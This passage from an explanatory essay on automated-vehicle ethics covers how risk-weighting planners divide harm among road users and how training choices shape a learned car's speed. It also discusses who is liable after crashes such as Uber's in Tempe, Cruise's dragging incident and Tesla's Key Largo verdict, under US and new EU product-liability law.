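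All but the first are terms in the cost function. Overall risk, equality and maximin each have their own weight, while the responsibility term uses the same weight as overall risk and is subtracted. An invented example of a car between a truck and a cyclist shows how much the weights matter. The risks are in millionths:

| Position | Occupant's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
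| Near the truck | 8 | 1 | 4.5 | 7 |
| Middle | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Near the cyclist | 1 | 5 | 3.0 | 4 |

If only the average risk counts, the car drives near the cyclist, which is also the safest place for its occupant. If the average and the difference in risk have equal weight, the middle is best, with a score of 4.5 against 7 near the cyclist. The car moves back towards the cyclist once the weight on the difference drops below a sixth of the weight on the average. The maximin principle mostly affects speed and has little influence on position, because hitting the cyclist would be about equally bad from any position.

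Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights to test the planner, but thought the final weights should come from a consensus among all road users.

### Who got hurt in the simulation

The Munich researchers ran the ethical planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and compared it with two others. A selfish planner minimised only the risk to its own car, and the other ignored risk. Vulnerable road users faced much less risk with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the car's own risk was similar.

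*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) repeats the comparison with weights from an online survey. The table shows H summed over all simulated collisions. The column for people in other vehicles is Geisslinger's figure for everyone outside the car minus the figure for vulnerable road users.

| Planner | Own occupants | Vulnerable road users | People in other vehicles | Total |
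|---|---|---|---|---|
| No account of risk | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Ethical (survey weights) | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Overall risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

Even the selfish planner more than halved the harm to vulnerable road users compared with the planner that ignored risk, because a car that avoids collisions to protect its occupants also avoids hitting cyclists. Switching from the selfish planner to the ethical one cut that harm further, from 3.41 to 1.50, and raised the harm to the car's occupants by only 6%.

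Geisslinger describes this as moving harm from vulnerable road users to the automated car, but harm to that car's occupants rose by 0.51, while harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07. About two thirds of the extra harm therefore fell on people who had not chosen to ride in the automated car, though most of them were at least inside a vehicle. The simulation produced few collisions, so this split could be partly chance. Even so, a carmaker should report harm for more than two groups, because people outside the automated car did better overall while those in other vehicles did worse.

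The planner based only on overall risk did nearly as well as the full combination. Adding equality and maximin reduced harm to vulnerable road users by another 0.08 but raised total harm by 0.31. On these figures, most of the benefit came from counting other people's risk at all.

Equality alone protected vulnerable road users best. Compared with minimising overall risk, it reduced harm to them by 0.69 units but increased harm to everyone else by about 6. The planner may have made risks more equal by raising the lower one. Maximin alone harmed vulnerable road users more than the selfish planner did, even though it is supposed to put the worst-off first. Perhaps the car was avoiding unlikely but severe collisions by accepting milder ones that were far more likely.

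Limiting acceptable risk reduced total harm about ten times as much as replacing the selfish planner with the ethical one. When Geisslinger added a limit of one in 100,000 to the ethical planner, total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00, while the split between the groups stayed about the same. In another test, a car without a limit overtook a slow scooter despite heavy oncoming traffic, but the same car with a strict limit stayed behind the scooter. How much risk a car takes to save time may therefore matter more to a pedestrian than how the car divides the remaining risk.

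Tightening the limit to one in a million raised the harm again, to 12.73. The increase probably comes from a flaw in the simulation, where the other vehicles follow fixed paths and will drive into a car that slows down. For the same reason, Geisslinger could not test the responsibility principle. Many of the scenarios were deliberately dangerous, so the results can be used to compare planners but not to predict injuries on a real road.

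Geisslinger found that the selfish car and the ethical car usually took only slightly different paths in any one scenario, although the harm over 2,000 scenarios was clearly different. This is the statistical trolley problem in practice, so a passenger, witness or crash investigator would be unlikely to notice a selfish setting from one drive.

### Objections to the planner

Geisslinger's survey is a weak basis for anyone's weights. The 247 usable participants were mostly young German men who had found it through social media or a journal article. Their answers gave average weights of 53.5% to overall risk, 34.7% to maximin and 11.7% to equality, but individuals differed widely. Participants answered from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which road user they would be, which is a better method than having people imagine themselves as buyers. Geisslinger presents the survey as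 a method for connecting moral views to software and concedes that the sample is not representative.

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, responded to the Munich planner in the journal that had published it. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, the published criticism is that the planner takes some principles out of context, and that these can conflict in certain scenarios. The Munich researchers trace maximin, for example, to John Rawls's theory of justice, but Rawls used it to judge the basic institutions of a society, not to decide whether a car should plan around the worst conceivable collision in the next two seconds. The simulation suggests that a car shouldn't do this, at least not without regard to probability.

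The objection that the principles conflict is weaker, since people's interests on the road conflict too. But resolving each conflict with a weighted sum provides no reason for the result. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) report the related criticism that such planners lack transparency about how their designers chose the principles and how the software settles conflicts between them.

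Their own method shows how hard this is to fix. They simulated a car behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a narrow road with no oncoming traffic, where a double line forbids overtaking. They scored four paths for how well each served a policymaker who wants the car to stay in its lane, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants to be safe and comfortable. When the three counted equally, overtaking with the smallest gap scored best and staying behind the cyclist scored worst.

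Although the weights are equal, the three scoring formulas also strongly affect the result. Driving one metre over the line lowers the policymaker's score from 1 to about 0.82 at that moment. Passing one metre closer than the cyclist's safe distance lowers the cyclist's score by the same amount, though few cyclists would agree that the two matter equally. Following for too long lowers both the driver's and the cyclist's scores, which counts heavily against waiting. Suryana and colleagues stress that the ranking changes with the weights, but it would also change with how the formulas convert distance and time into scores, which the weights alone don't show.

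### Risk as other people see it

The Munich planner estimates everyone's risk from the information available to the automated car. In their 2026 paper, Tolksdorf and colleagues object that other road users may not have the same information. For example, when an automated car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead, the planner has the car's exact path, but the other driver doesn't know it and may be startled into braking or swerving.

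The researchers tested three versions of a planner. The egoistic version minimised risk from the automated car's perspective, the altruistic version minimised it from other road users' perspectives, and the collective version minimised the average of the two. To estimate risk from another driver's perspective, the planner had to estimate how predictable the car's next move would look to that driver. They ran 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where traffic merged and 65 from recordings of an American motorway.

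The collective planner lowered the risk score of each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the egoistic planner, depending on how uncertain they were about the car's movements. It raised the car's own score by 7.5% to 8.7%. In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left in front of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car waited. Across the T-junction scenarios, the collective car covered only about 1% less distance than the egoistic car.

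The altruistic planner did worst overall. Compared with the collective planner, it put the automated car at much greater risk without consistently making other people much safer. So applying an "others first" rule to all driving could be wasteful as well as hard to sell. The study did not examine unavoidable crashes, so this result doesn't count against putting a pedestrian first in one.

These figures are risk scores, not injuries, and part of the improvement comes from other people's uncertainty, which the researchers set by hand at three levels. If a driver feels unsafe but would react sensibly anyway, reducing that uncertainty makes the drive more pleasant but doesn't prevent a crash. The other vehicles in the simulation could not react to the automated car, so the study could not test whether surprising someone causes a collision. The scenarios involve junctions, merging and motorway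 traffic, so they offer little direct evidence about pedestrians. Still, the basic objection seems right. A pedestrian who steps back from the kerb because she can't tell what a car will do is worse off, and a planner based only on the car's perspective leaves out that effect.

### Evidence from the road

Fleet records are a better test than simulations if they count each group of road users separately. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that, over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, the company's cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had, 82% fewer with cyclists, and 96% fewer with other vehicles at junctions.

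Waymo has a stake in these results, and the comparison depends on how its researchers estimated the human rate, but those factors can't explain away reductions this large. The reductions look much more like Program A than Program B, since pedestrians and cyclists gained nearly as much as people in vehicles. Reed and colleagues describe an earlier Waymo study of 72 fatal crashes. In simulation, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver whose manoeuvre had led to it.

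A large overall reduction in risk can still shift some risk from one group to another. Reed and colleagues cite Goodall's 2021 finding that other vehicles were 4.8 times as likely to hit an automated vehicle from behind as to hit a human-driven one. Goodall suspected that where and when the automated vehicles stopped at junctions had contributed. Uber faced the same trade-off with its braking threshold. Stopping early for a doubtful pedestrian is probably the better choice, because a rear-end collision is usually milder than hitting someone on foot, but the driver behind has not agreed to the added risk.

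Risk can also differ among pedestrians if the car detects some of them later than others. In 2023 researchers at King's College London and other universities tested eight pedestrian detectors on street photographs and found that the detectors missed children considerably more often than adults, with a smaller gap by skin tone. These were research detectors working on single images, whereas a robotaxi tracks a person over many frames and usually also has lidar and radar, so the gaps may be much smaller on the road.

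Even a short delay in the car's response could matter when a pedestrian is behind the van. Suppose a car passes at 33 km/h and responds to an adult in 0.5 seconds but to a child in 0.8. It stops in time for the adult but hits the child at about 19 km/h. European and German law forbid weighting people by personal characteristics such as age, but this car's software contains no weight for age. A company could therefore find the problem only by timing the car's response to test figures of different sizes, clothing and skin tones.

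### When no engineer writes the rule

An inspector can read the Munich planner's weight on equality and ask who chose it, but a network that learns to drive from recordings has no such number. Reed and colleagues argued in 2021 that no collection of examples could cover every situation, that a system trained on examples would not learn why a behaviour was right, and that it could not justify its actions after a crash. Companies have since put learned driving systems on public roads despite the gaps in their examples, but the other two objections still apply. Awad and colleagues add that even when a machine's decisions prove biased, it can be unclear whether the bias comes from the software or from the human behaviour it learned.

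In the van example, the company's choice to train a network on recordings of human drivers affects the car's speed. If those drivers pass parked vans at 50 km/h, a network that imitates them will too. The recordings will probably not include the rare event that makes this speed dangerous, a child stepping out. If that happens once in 5 million passes, a collection of one million passes has about an 82% chance of containing no such case.

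Training by reward and penalty can correct this, but the result depends on numbers that someone has to choose. Suppose the network earns one point for every second it saves and loses a fixed number of points for hitting a child. Driving at 50 km/h instead of 30 earns 9.6 points per pass and loses, on average, one five-millionth of the penalty, so the faster speed scores better unless the penalty is more than 48 million points. An engineer might think a penalty of one million points very strict and still train a car that drives past the van at 50 km/h.

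How often dangerous events occur in the simulation matters just as much. If children step out 100 times as often there as they do in real streets, any penalty above 480,000 points makes the car slow to 30 km/h, so the engineer's one million is now enough. Developers often show a network dangerous events more frequently than they occur on the road, because it needs many examples to learn from. This also changes how much of the occupants' time a child's safety is worth, whether or not the developers intend it.

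Reed and colleagues want governments to define the goals for driving software, with advice from citizens, and to revise them as experience accumulates. Carmakers could still give their cars a distinctive style, but they could no longer compete on how fast their cars pass the van. A public body would be in charge of that trade-off, which affects everyone on the street. But an official penalty would not be enough, because the same penalty can produce either speed depending on how often children appear in training. A government would also have to test how the finished car drives.

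The company can run such tests before release without understanding the network's inner workings. Geisslinger found some scenarios in which the paths chosen under different ethical principles were, on average, more than 10 metres apart after two seconds. A car that favours its occupants would be easier to recognise in those scenarios than in ordinary traffic. The company could run each new version of its network through them, record the risk to occupants, pedestrians and people in other vehicles separately, and compare the results with those of the previous version. It could also send the car at different speeds past the van with a child behind it. If the network selects 50 km/h in that test and the company releases it anyway, the company has accepted that speed, even though no engineer specified it.

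## 2018 to 2026: Who answers when an automated car injures or kills

A company can accept a risk when it releases a car and still deny responsibility after the car hurts someone. By 2016, Volvo and Audi had promised to pay for harm their automated systems caused. The best-documented crashes since then involved other companies, which mostly settled privately, blamed a human driver, or did both.

### The operator and the company in Tempe

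Uber's test car detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it killed her in March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, well away from a crosswalk. The NTSB found that the software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. The car was roughly 110 metres away when it first detected her, travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h). Braking at the 7 m/s² that Uber allowed would have stopped it in about 29 metres, so the crash became unavoidable only because the car failed to react for more than four seconds.

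At 1.2 seconds before the crash, Uber's design relied on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had been looking down for about five seconds. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. According to Fortune (2019), the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Uber could check afterwards whether its operators had watched the road, but it rarely did. The NTSB concluded that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed to the crash.

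Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for a neighbouring county. In a letter of 4 March, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons. She returned the case and advised having an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

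Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Its spokeswoman expressed regret and listed safety improvements, according to Streetsblog (2019). Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact, which comes close to admitting that better software would have saved her.

Charging Vasquez was reasonable, since watching the road was her job. But Uber had removed her colleague from the car, seldom checked on her, and designed the car to hold back its brakes. Polk gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether she thought Uber had behaved acceptably or only doubted that a jury would convict it.

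### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact.

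Cruise had designed its cars to pull out of traffic after some kinds of crash, which is usually sensible because a stopped car can cause another one. In this case, the car dragged a person who was underneath it. A human driver would probably have realised that someone might be there and stayed put. Cruise could reasonably blame the first collision mostly on the driver who fled, but the dragging resulted from its own software.

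The next day, Cruise told journalists that its car had braked hard, but did not mention the dragging. In meetings with regulators, its staff played a video instead of explaining what had happened, although connection problems interrupted it in some meetings. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise intended to deceive them.

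California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. It also admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement with federal prosecutors. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. The public penalties were all for reporting failures. Because Cruise settled privately with the pedestrian, no court judged the rule that made the car pull over.

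### A jury divides the fault

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to watch the road. In April 2019, George McGee was using it on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. His Model S ran a stop sign at 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

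The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, lists facts that the two sides largely agreed on. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV, but it did not brake or warn McGee about them. McGee had pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's limit of 45 mph for such roads. About a minute before the crash, the car had displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake. In the three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often got round them by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

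Before the trial, Tesla said that the crash "had nothing to do with" Autopilot and blamed a distracted driver, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reported that Tesla also refused to settle for $60 million. In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", according to Insurance Journal (2026).

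It mattered that the victims were bystanders, who shared none of the fault and had never agreed to the terms on the car's touchscreen. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that in most fatal Autopilot crashes, the person who died was the Tesla's driver. Most American states award nothing to a claimant who bears most of the fault, so with the same division of blame, McGee himself would have received nothing.

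Tesla appealed. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), four business groups argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs faulted Tesla for leaving out three features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check the driver's attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The groups argue that none of these was standard in the industry and that the extra braking could have caused rear-end collisions. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce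 (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court does not appear to have ruled.

The business groups have a point about braking, which involves the same trade-off as Uber's threshold. They are less convincing about the block on unsuitable roads. Tesla told owners in its manual to use automatic steering only on highways and other limited-access roads, but the software let them use it elsewhere. The same software lowered the speed limit on ordinary roads, so it could evidently distinguish them from highways. Since 2017, General Motors had been selling a driver-assistance system that worked only on mapped highways and monitored the driver's eyes. Tesla's best argument is about causation, since the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot.

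### A death on Interstate 80

At about 2:35 a.m. on 22 October 2026, a Tesla hit and killed a 71-year-old man crossing Interstate 80 on foot in Vallejo, California. The driver told the California Highway Patrol that Full Self-Driving was active and handed over his dash-camera footage, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Driver Told CHP Full Self-Driving Was Active in Fatal I-80 Crash* (2026).

The fullest account is IT之家's *特斯拉美国FSD再陷致命事故* (2026), a Chinese summary of American news reports. The man walked from the right shoulder towards the median, into the path of the Tesla, which was travelling at about 70 mph (113 km/h). The footage shows the car braking and steering left before its right front corner hit him. At least one other vehicle then struck him as he lay on the road, and its driver did not stop.

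Police have not cited the Tesla driver, though a spokesman said prosecutors could still bring charges if the investigation finds negligence. As of early November, the only evidence that Full Self-Driving was on was the driver's word. A dash camera can't show whether the software or the driver turned the wheel. If the software did, it made the kind of emergency manoeuvre that people had asked von Hugo about, but the driver would still be responsible for supervising it.

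The car's own records could resolve this, and Tesla has the best access to them. In another crash, Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was engaged when a car crossed a median in New Jersey and killed a man. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* that the data was redacted. Settlements also keep evidence about how the car behaved from the public, though a family may be right to accept one. Chen (2026) reported in *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving* that Tesla settled a lawsuit in June 2026 over a pedestrian killed in Arizona in 2023. That September, it settled a case about Autopilot and a fire truck just before a jury could decide it, as Carscoops reported in *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* (2026).

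### What Mercedes-Benz accepted, and where

Mercedes-Benz went further than Tesla. It began selling Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, in Germany in 2022 and in the United States in late 2023. Many news reports said the company would accept legal responsibility while the system was driving.

That responsibility was limited. Under German law, the owner's insurer pays the victim first, as Audi had explained in 2017, and can try to recover the money from the manufacturer if the product was defective. The driver may look away from the road but must take over promptly when the system signals, or when it obviously can no longer handle the situation. Drive Pilot gave the driver ten seconds to respond. Mercedes-Benz therefore answered for the system's driving under the conditions it was built for, but not for a driver who slept through the signal. Volvo had made similar exceptions in 2015.

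According to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, the American version worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), by day, in good weather and with readable lane markings. It cost $2,500 a year. No injury caused by the system seems to have become public, so nobody has tested the company's promise in court.

In January 2026 Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class. The company's new system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, can drive on city streets, but a human has to supervise it and remains the driver. Company representatives told WardsAuto that they had reassessed American regulation, which requires approval state by state, and Drive Pilot's value to customers. Spokesman Tobias Mueller said that Mercedes-Benz did not want to sell a system with little benefit and expected a better one within two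 or three years. Dnistran adds that Drive Pilot was very expensive to build. The company is still working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h) and testing a Level 4 robotaxi in Abu Dhabi.

Fear of lawsuits is not among these explanations, and the commercial reasons are sufficient. Few people would pay $2,500 a year for a system that works only in slow traffic on some highways in two states.

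The change still affects who answers for a crash. Drive Pilot operated on roads with hardly any pedestrians, so Mercedes-Benz had accepted the driver's role where von Hugo's question would seldom arise. The new system drives on city streets, where a child may well step out from behind a van, and the customer is responsible there. The software may brake or steer before the customer can react, using priorities the customer has never seen.

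### Would society accept a death?

Waymo's robotaxis have no human driver who could share the blame. At a technology conference in San Francisco in October 2025, an interviewer asked the company's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whether society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi. "I think that society will," she replied. Several headlines turned this into a claim that the public was ready for a Waymo to kill someone.

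Mawakana also thought the challenge was to make sure society held companies to a high enough safety standard. She said Waymo worried about such a day, treated it as a matter of "when" rather than "whether", and planned for it. She criticised companies that did not publish what was happening with their fleets, and argued that a company has to earn the right to put its cars on the road by being open.

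In context, she was making a prediction, not asking anyone to excuse Waymo. The prediction is plausible, since people already tolerate tens of thousands of road deaths a year in the United States alone. But society can accept that a service will sometimes kill people and still expect the company to explain and pay for each death. Mawakana did not say in her answer what Waymo would owe a victim's family, and the interviewer's question was not about that. The headlines also failed to distinguish deaths that occur despite good design from deaths that follow from a poor choice of rule, which people might be right to refuse even if they accept the first kind.

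### Should makers carry the blame?

In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin gave an early argument for limiting manufacturers' liability. If automated cars would save many lives, society has a moral reason to want them soon, but a manufacturer that had to bear full responsibility for every crash might decide not to build them. Full liability could therefore lead to more deaths than it prevents. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would still keep enough liability to give manufacturers a reason to improve their cars.

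They also consider making the occupant responsible for intervening, but accept this only while occupants can prevent crashes, because people are bad at watching for an emergency that almost never happens. Once the car does all the driving, they suggest that its users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. Every user takes the same small risk of hurting someone, and whose car does so is a matter of luck, so they think it unfair to place the whole burden on that user.

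How strongly liability would deter makers depends on the size of the awards. Suppose a million automated cars each travel 20,000 km a year and cause 0.7 deaths per billion kilometres, roughly a tenth of the American rate for human drivers. They would kill 14 people a year. At $10 million a death, the bill would be $140 per car per year, which a maker could easily add to the price. If every death led to a verdict like the $243 million one against Tesla, the bill would be about $3,400 per car per year. Ordinary compensation probably wouldn't keep a much safer car off the market, but frequent punitive damages could. That is a reason to reserve punitive damages for bad conduct, but it doesn't justify excusing makers from paying.

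Spreading the cost among users can also weaken carmakers' incentive to improve safety, a drawback that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's emphasis on luck tends to hide. Users can't change the software, and if they pay through a general tax, a company gains little by fixing cars that hit twice as many cyclists as a competitor's. Insurance premiums that vary by model would work better, because buyers would notice the difference.

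Other philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that people are responsible for a machine's behavior only if they can predict and control it, and that neither the makers nor the users of a machine that learns can fully do so.

The crashes in Tempe, San Francisco and Key Largo don't fit this description well. Uber's engineers set the delay before braking, Cruise's engineers designed the car to pull over after a crash, and Tesla let owners use Autopilot on roads that its manual warned against. The difficulty was dividing responsibility among several people and a company that had all contributed. Matthias's argument applies better to a driving network that responds late to children when no engineer intended or noticed the delay.

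Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids gave the main reply in 2016. They argued that the people who decide how an automated car will respond bear more responsibility than a driver in an emergency, because they have time to deliberate and consult others and so have fewer excuses.

The engineer has time to deliberate because she decides in advance, but that also means she can't see the child. She chooses a rule for thousands of possible emergencies, and even with a good rule, a car will sometimes kill someone who would have survived under a different one. The company should then pay compensation and explain its choice, but it may deserve no blame. It deserves blame if it chose a rule it couldn't defend, or released a learned system without checking how that system treats people outside the car. A company can know that it skipped those tests even if, as Matthias rightly says, nobody could have predicted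 the particular movement that killed someone.

### Product liability in December 2026

EU member states must apply the new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Cars sold before then stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive makes clear that software is a product and that a manufacturer can be liable for a defect in an update it supplies later. An injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive also lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

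The outcome in Key Largo would probably have been different under these rules:

| | Florida law | New EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Whose expectations of safety count | An ordinary consumer's | The public's at large |
| A driver is also at fault | The maker pays its own share | The maker owes the victim everything and can seek a contribution from the driver |
| Punitive damages | Allowed in some cases | Not part of the directive |

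Tesla's 33% share was $42.6 million, so the jury valued the whole loss at about $129 million. A European court would be unlikely to value it that highly, but if it did, Tesla would owe the full $129 million and no punitive damages. Liability for the full loss protects victims better when the driver has no money. A carmaker also gains less by pointing out that the driver was mostly to blame.

American product liability is mainly state law. Under federal law, meeting a federal vehicle safety standard does not exempt a carmaker from common-law claims. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have stopped states from regulating the design of automated vehicles while preserving those claims, but the Senate did not pass it. The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their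 developers, but it has not become law.

States are also moving in opposite directions on manufacturers' responsibility. In Florida, Senate Bill 1616 would have limited the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems and restricted punitive damages against them. It stalled in committee in March 2026, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), though its sponsor can reintroduce it. Since July 2026, California has allowed police to send the manufacturer a notice when a car without a human driver breaks a traffic law. The notice is a record for the regulator, not a fine, but it identifies the company as the party that has to answer.

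### Can a victim challenge the rule?

Suppose a carmaker programs an automated car to give harm to its occupant twice the weight of harm to anyone else. The car brakes in its lane, as designed, and kills a pedestrian. Because nothing malfunctioned, the pedestrian's family would have to argue that the rule itself was defective.

Florida law gives them two tests to use. The consumer-expectations test considers whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. This suits a buyer better than a pedestrian, and a carmaker could cite Gill's finding that people expect automated cars to favour their occupants. The risk-utility test suits the family's case much better. It considers whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and whether the product was unreasonably unsafe without it. In the earlier example, the alternative design would give the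 pedestrian equal weight, which costs nothing to install. The car would then have swerved instead of braking straight, cutting the combined risk from 0.31 to 0.22.

The family also has to show that the rule probably caused her death. Her risk of dying was 0.30 when the car braked and would have been 0.02 if it had swerved. The other rule would therefore have prevented about 93% of such deaths, which should be enough to show causation in her case.

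The company would reply that every such rule is a trade-off and that the court is judging it in hindsight, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues about automatic braking. This defence is reasonable if the company compared the options in advance and can show its reasons, but poor if it never considered the pedestrian. But if the appeal court accepts the argument broadly in Tesla's case, families in Florida will find it harder to challenge any design choice that benefits someone.

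In Europe, the strength of a family's claim depends on the type of vehicle. The directive presumes that a product is defective when it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. One such requirement, which covers fully automated vehicles but not driver assistance or Level 3 systems, forbids ranking people outside the vehicle below its occupants. If a court orders disclosure and the company's files show that occupants were given double weight, the family would have a strong claim against the rule itself. They would have a harder case against a car that always brakes in its lane, because it uses no weights that disclosure could reveal.

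Ordinary driving is much harder to challenge anywhere. In the earlier example of a car between a truck and a cyclist, the cyclist's risk was 5 in a million when the car drove close by and 3 in a million when it stayed in the middle. Only 40% of the cyclists who died would have lived if the car had stayed in the middle, so a family could not show that the car's position probably caused the death. The family would also lose under the risk-utility test, because driving near the cyclist gave the lowest combined risk.

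A company could therefore shift danger onto cyclists across its whole fleet and win all of these lawsuits. Only someone with data on the whole fleet, most likely a regulator, could show the pattern. NHTSA can order a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, but to order one here it would have to decide that an unfair division of risk counts as a defect even when total deaths have fallen.
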